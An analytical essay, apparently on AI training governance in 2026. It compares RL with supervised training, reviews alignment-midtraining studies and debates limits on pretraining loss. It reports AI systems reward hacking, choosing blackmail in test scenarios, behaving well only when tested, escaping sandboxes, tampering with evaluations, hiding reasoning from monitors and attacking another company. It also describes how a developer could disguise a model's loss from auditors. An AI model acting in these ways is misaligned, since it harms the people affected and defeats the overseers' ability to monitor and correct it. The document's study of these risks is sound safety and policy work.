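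Their other experiments support the idea that reasons matter as well as actions. They wrote scenarios much like the test, sampled answers and kept only those in which the model resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled answers with an extra prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the prompt before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. Azarbal and colleagues used the same procedure with a bad prompt, and it had the opposite effect. So developers have considerably more control over what a model learns when they shape the text around its actions than when they only filter the actions.

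What a model was trained on before fine-tuning can matter too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models fine-tuned on identical examples generalised to different values because they had first been trained on different documents about their intended values. A developer who inspects only the fine-tuning data could therefore miss part of what determines the result.

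### Whether the values survive reinforcement learning

Few frontier developers are likely to give up RL, so it matters whether the effects of early training on values last through it. Tice and colleagues found that these effects lasted through SFT followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. They did not test RL with verifiable rewards, the kind of RL developers use to teach reasoning.

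Kutasov and colleagues applied RL to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already been trained on documents about the constitution, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents lasted, and the models continued to improve. But RL for harmlessness rewards the values that the documents teach, so this was a mild test. In the comments on Dearnaley's *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* (2026), one reader found it suspicious that the experiment left out RL for helpfulness or ability, since trying hard to complete a task might be what leads a model to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack tasks that reward hacking.

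OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a harder test. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini and 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues. They trained one copy of the model on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

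On the multiple-choice scenarios by Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, the models trained on documents about good AI and bad AI scored similarly on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model trained without these documents. On tasks that required using tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The values in the documents therefore had some effect on answers to questions similar to the documents, but little effect on the behaviour that matters most for safety.

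This result counts against the proposal, though it covers one set of documents at one point in training. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, and that fictional scenarios may work less well than the descriptions of a model's intended principles that Anthropic used. Dearnaley wrote in the comments on his 2026 post that he had never meant to claim the problem was solved, and that most studies find a roughly fivefold reduction in misaligned behaviour.

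In the OpenAI experiment, scores on every conversation test except the one about blackmail rose during RL, although nobody was rewarding good behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, RL on coding tasks made behaviour much worse, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen tasks that the model could hack. This is some evidence that a bad reward does more harm than RL itself, though the experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

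### Which risks would go away without reinforcement learning

The table gives a judgement on each kind of risk, based on these arguments and experiments. "Human examples" means a fixed dataset written by people, and "selected outputs" means repeated fine-tuning on the model's own best-scoring attempts.

| Risk | Mainly comes from | With human examples | With selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds and exploits flaws in a score | Repeated selection by the score | Mostly gone | Remains |
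| Narrow misbehaviour spreads to other situations | What the examples or rewards suggest about the assistant | Remains, but people can inspect the data | Remains |
| Traits pass from a teacher without visible signs | Data from a related model | Gone | Remains |
| The model succeeds in ways nobody foresaw | Long, open-ended tasks with distant rewards | Much smaller | Remains |
| The model pursues its loss or reward as a goal | Unknown | Probably smaller | Probably much the same |

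The first row is the only one where the training algorithm, meaning the loop of attempts and scores, is clearly the main cause. Removing that loop would make training much safer, but replacing the policy gradient inside it with a supervised loss would do little. Most supervised methods that come close to RL in ability keep the loop. A student distilled from an RL-trained model avoids it, but can still copy whatever its teacher learned from a flawed score.

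The main advantage of fixed data is that people can inspect it, and inspection works best on small sets of human examples with visible faults. But in the experiments by Azarbal and by Cloud, people reading the data would have approved examples that later caused harm. Developers therefore also have to test the trained model, whichever method they use.

How much safer supervised training would be also depends on the task. When a model writes short formal proofs, a sound proof checker leaves almost nothing to exploit, so RL adds little risk of this kind. But nobody can reliably score how well a model runs a business for a year, and the model may find a way to cheat far more easily than a way to succeed honestly. Human examples would reduce the risk most for tasks like this, but these are also the tasks where examples are hardest to get and where a model that only imitates is most likely to fall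 short.

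## Limits on pretraining and limits on reinforcement learning

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on RL, and in August 2026 both stopped some of it over safety concerns. In November, Anthropic also announced a delay in pretraining its next model. How much such measures slow AI progress depends on which stage of training produces new abilities.

### The pauses of August and the delay of November

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. During the pause, it secured its research environments, tested them for weaknesses and expanded its monitoring.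 It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about the model's alignment and the company's safeguards.

OpenAI also paused any work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, whether or not this work trained a model. The immediate danger came mostly from what the models could do while running, rather than from how training updated them. A model in pretraining only predicts existing text, so it cannot attack anything, but a model in RL on software tasks runs commands repeatedly, and any weakness in the sandbox may let it escape. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning carries the same risk because the model has to run its programs before anyone can select the good ones.

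Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, had stopped using its higher-risk RL environments (an environment is a set of tasks with a sandbox and scoring). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted all the leading companies to follow predictable limits that outsiders could verify, rather than make ad hoc decisions.

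On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that these models required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic delayed mainly to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Protecting the weights is a good reason to delay pretraining in particular, because anyone who steals a strong base model can do the post-training themselves.

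One commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent this time on post-training anyway. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even a real delay may do little to slow progress if the company can keep improving its existing base models through RL.

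### A common limit on pretraining loss

The companies made these decisions separately. In his post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki proposes common limits, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit and a new milestone.

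Pachocki chose loss because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Benchmarks also go out of date as models master them, whereas loss has remained useful since GPT-2. He worries most that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results quite suddenly, and he thinks the same could happen with pretraining methods as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

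There may be little time to agree on a limit. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and a model at about 0.76 already exists. At the rate of decline that Cotra and colleagues measured after February 2026, loss would reach that range in about five or six months.

One advantage of limiting loss rather than computing power is that developers can't use more efficient algorithms to train a better model within the limit. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, developers under a compute limit can use the savings to train a better model. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, so a threshold at that level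 would have missed them.

Both kinds of limit could miss advances made in other ways if they apply only to pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that planned rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI, even though companies were already turning to other methods, such as long reasoning.

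Pachocki concedes this point and lists three other drawbacks. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, so a regulator can't infer from a given figure what the model can do. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. And developers use different test and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.

It is hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits because the minimum loss is unknown. Suppose it were 0.60. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Equal steps in loss could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

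Comparison between companies is a more manageable problem. Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, because smaller pieces are usually easier to predict. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{average bytes per token}}.$$

A model with a loss of 0.80 on four-byte tokens and another with a loss of 0.60 on three-byte tokens both score about 0.29 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well. Companies would still need a shared test set, and a neutral party would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

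### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI systems from building their successors without human oversight. He also considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

The first objection is that a loss limit misses what RL adds. Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below a loss of 0.90 on OpenAI's code. They could still have built o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scores lower than either on Anthropic's capability index. This objection holds whether RL created the new abilities or only brought them out, because the finished models became more capable either way.

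Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z.

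An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a developer could use a less obvious one. Suppose a base model assigns 10% of its probability at every step to tokens that make no sense there. The probability of each correct token falls by a tenth, which adds $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.805, and a short round of fine-tuning might restore its normal predictions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to check for hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that replaces next-token prediction with a different training objective.

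Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining may push developers to use more RL, where a flawed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score or aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's 2025 experiment with hackable coding tasks shows that flawed rewards can have these effects.

It is uncertain how far a limit on pretraining would push developers towards RL. In SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2026, pretraining uses 7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute, while post-training and RL use 55%. Moving all the pretraining compute to post-training and RL would therefore increase their compute by only about 13%. Moving pretraining researchers to RL could make a bigger difference if they found better methods.

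### Misalignment scores for larger and smaller models

Kaplan also cites evidence that Anthropic's larger models behave better. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, scores fell as the size of the pretrained model increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger base models are easier to align, a limit on pretraining would leave developers with models that behave worse and are probably trained with more RL.

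Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates these figures. Larger models are probably better at recognising tests, and may behave well only while a test lasts. Tests can also understate how well models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the test itself. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what OpenAI's researchers had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores are somewhat useful for ranking models.

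The trend from Haiku to Fable is therefore weak evidence that larger models behave better, because the four models may differ in their post-training as well as their size. A lower score also doesn't mean a model is less dangerous overall, since a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Pachocki expects testing to become less reliable as loss falls, in which case the scores of the largest models would be the hardest to trust.

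Kaplan proposes several measures for finished models and the companies that build them, instead of a single limit on loss. Developers would run capability benchmarks after all training is complete, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. External auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait for a period before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

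Kaplan accepts that monitoring is getting harder. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks developers can detect specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they make the monitoring models more capable as the monitored models grow.

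### Whether existing base models are enough

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They analysed a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down.

They doubt that a limit on pretraining would be effective because they find it plausible that current base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That system could then probably build even smarter AI without breaking the limit, for example by finding better RL methods. They therefore think any lasting slowdown has to cover more than pretraining.

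A loss limit might still slow progress. If frontier models follow the pattern that Shen and colleagues found in chess, a developer who had to keep using the same base model would need ten times as much RL compute for each further gain of the same size. Better RL algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed, though, and an AI researcher would be looking for them.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about a build-up of unused progress, which they call an overhang. Under a loss limit, companies could still discover better pretraining methods but couldn't use them to train a better model. A company could then apply several months of discoveries at once if the limit ended or if it broke the limit. Someone could also leak or steal the discoveries. The overhang would be smaller than under a limit on all abilities, because companies could keep improving their models through post-training. To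 reduce it further, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods.

They don't regard overhang as a decisive objection, because most ways of slowing AI down create one, and it does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They similarly argue that a limit that leaves RL out is incomplete but could establish a standard that developers later extend. Kaplan, by contrast, thinks an incomplete limit could make things worse by steering developers towards flawed rewards. An agreement could reduce that risk by requiring checks on RL environments from the start.

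### Rules for different answers about RL

If RL only brings out abilities from pretraining, it makes sense to limit pretraining, but early enough. OpenAI finished GPT-4 long before it learned how to use long reasoning to get the most out of models with a similar loss. Testing what a base model can do today may therefore badly underestimate what later methods will bring out. Developers would need to set the limit well above the loss at which they expect dangerous abilities, and protect the base models they already have from theft. If current base models already contain the abilities needed for a superhuman AI researcher, a limit on new ones comes too late to prevent one.

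If RL adds abilities, developers need to limit both stages. Loss can serve as the measure for pretraining, but RL has no equally simple one. Compute is easy to count, but better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same amount. A capability score reflects the combined effect of RL, supervised stages and long reasoning, so a regulator could use it without knowing how much each contributed. However, nobody can measure the finished model's abilities until the model has them. A workable rule might set a minimum loss for the base model and require developers to test the model regularly during RL and stop training when its score reaches an agreed level.

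If selection or distillation can replace RL, a rule that names RL is easy to avoid. A company could fine-tune its model on the model's best-scoring outputs for hundreds of rounds and argue that it had used only supervised learning. The rule should instead describe the process, for example "training on a model's own attempts after a score has selected, weighted or labelled them". The table compares the two approaches.

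| Method | Rule that names RL | Rule about scored attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on coding tasks | Applies | Applies |
| Many rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Open to dispute | Applies |
| Return conditioning with new attempts each round | Open to dispute | Applies |
| Fine-tuning on an RL-trained model's outputs | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the rule also covers other models' attempts |
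| Fine-tuning on programmers' solutions | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Distillation is the hardest case for a limit on RL. A developer could train a model with RL before the limit took effect, or get outputs from a company that hadn't accepted the limit, and then use supervised learning on those outputs to pass the abilities on to a new model. The rule could require developers to trace their training data back to the model that generated it. This is feasible for a purchased dataset of a million reasoning traces, but not for a web crawl that contains chatbot text from thousands of unknown sources.

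A rule about scored attempts could also be too broad. It could cover a university group that samples a hundred answers from a small model and keeps the correct ones, which poses little danger. The rule would need thresholds for the model's ability and the number of attempts, and it would need to account for whether the model can use tools that affect the outside world.

OpenAI's monitoring after the July incident already works somewhat like this. According to Help Net Security, it first covered RL training and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. That would include sampling programs for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The monitoring increases the compute needed for the activity it covers by an estimated 20%.

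Another kind of rule limits what a developer does with a finished model, so it applies however the model was trained. Tech Trenches reports that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic exempts research on safety, alignment and security, and decides for itself which projects qualify. A project to improve RL environments could be classed as either capabilities or safety research, since better rewards can make a model both more capable and less likely to cheat.
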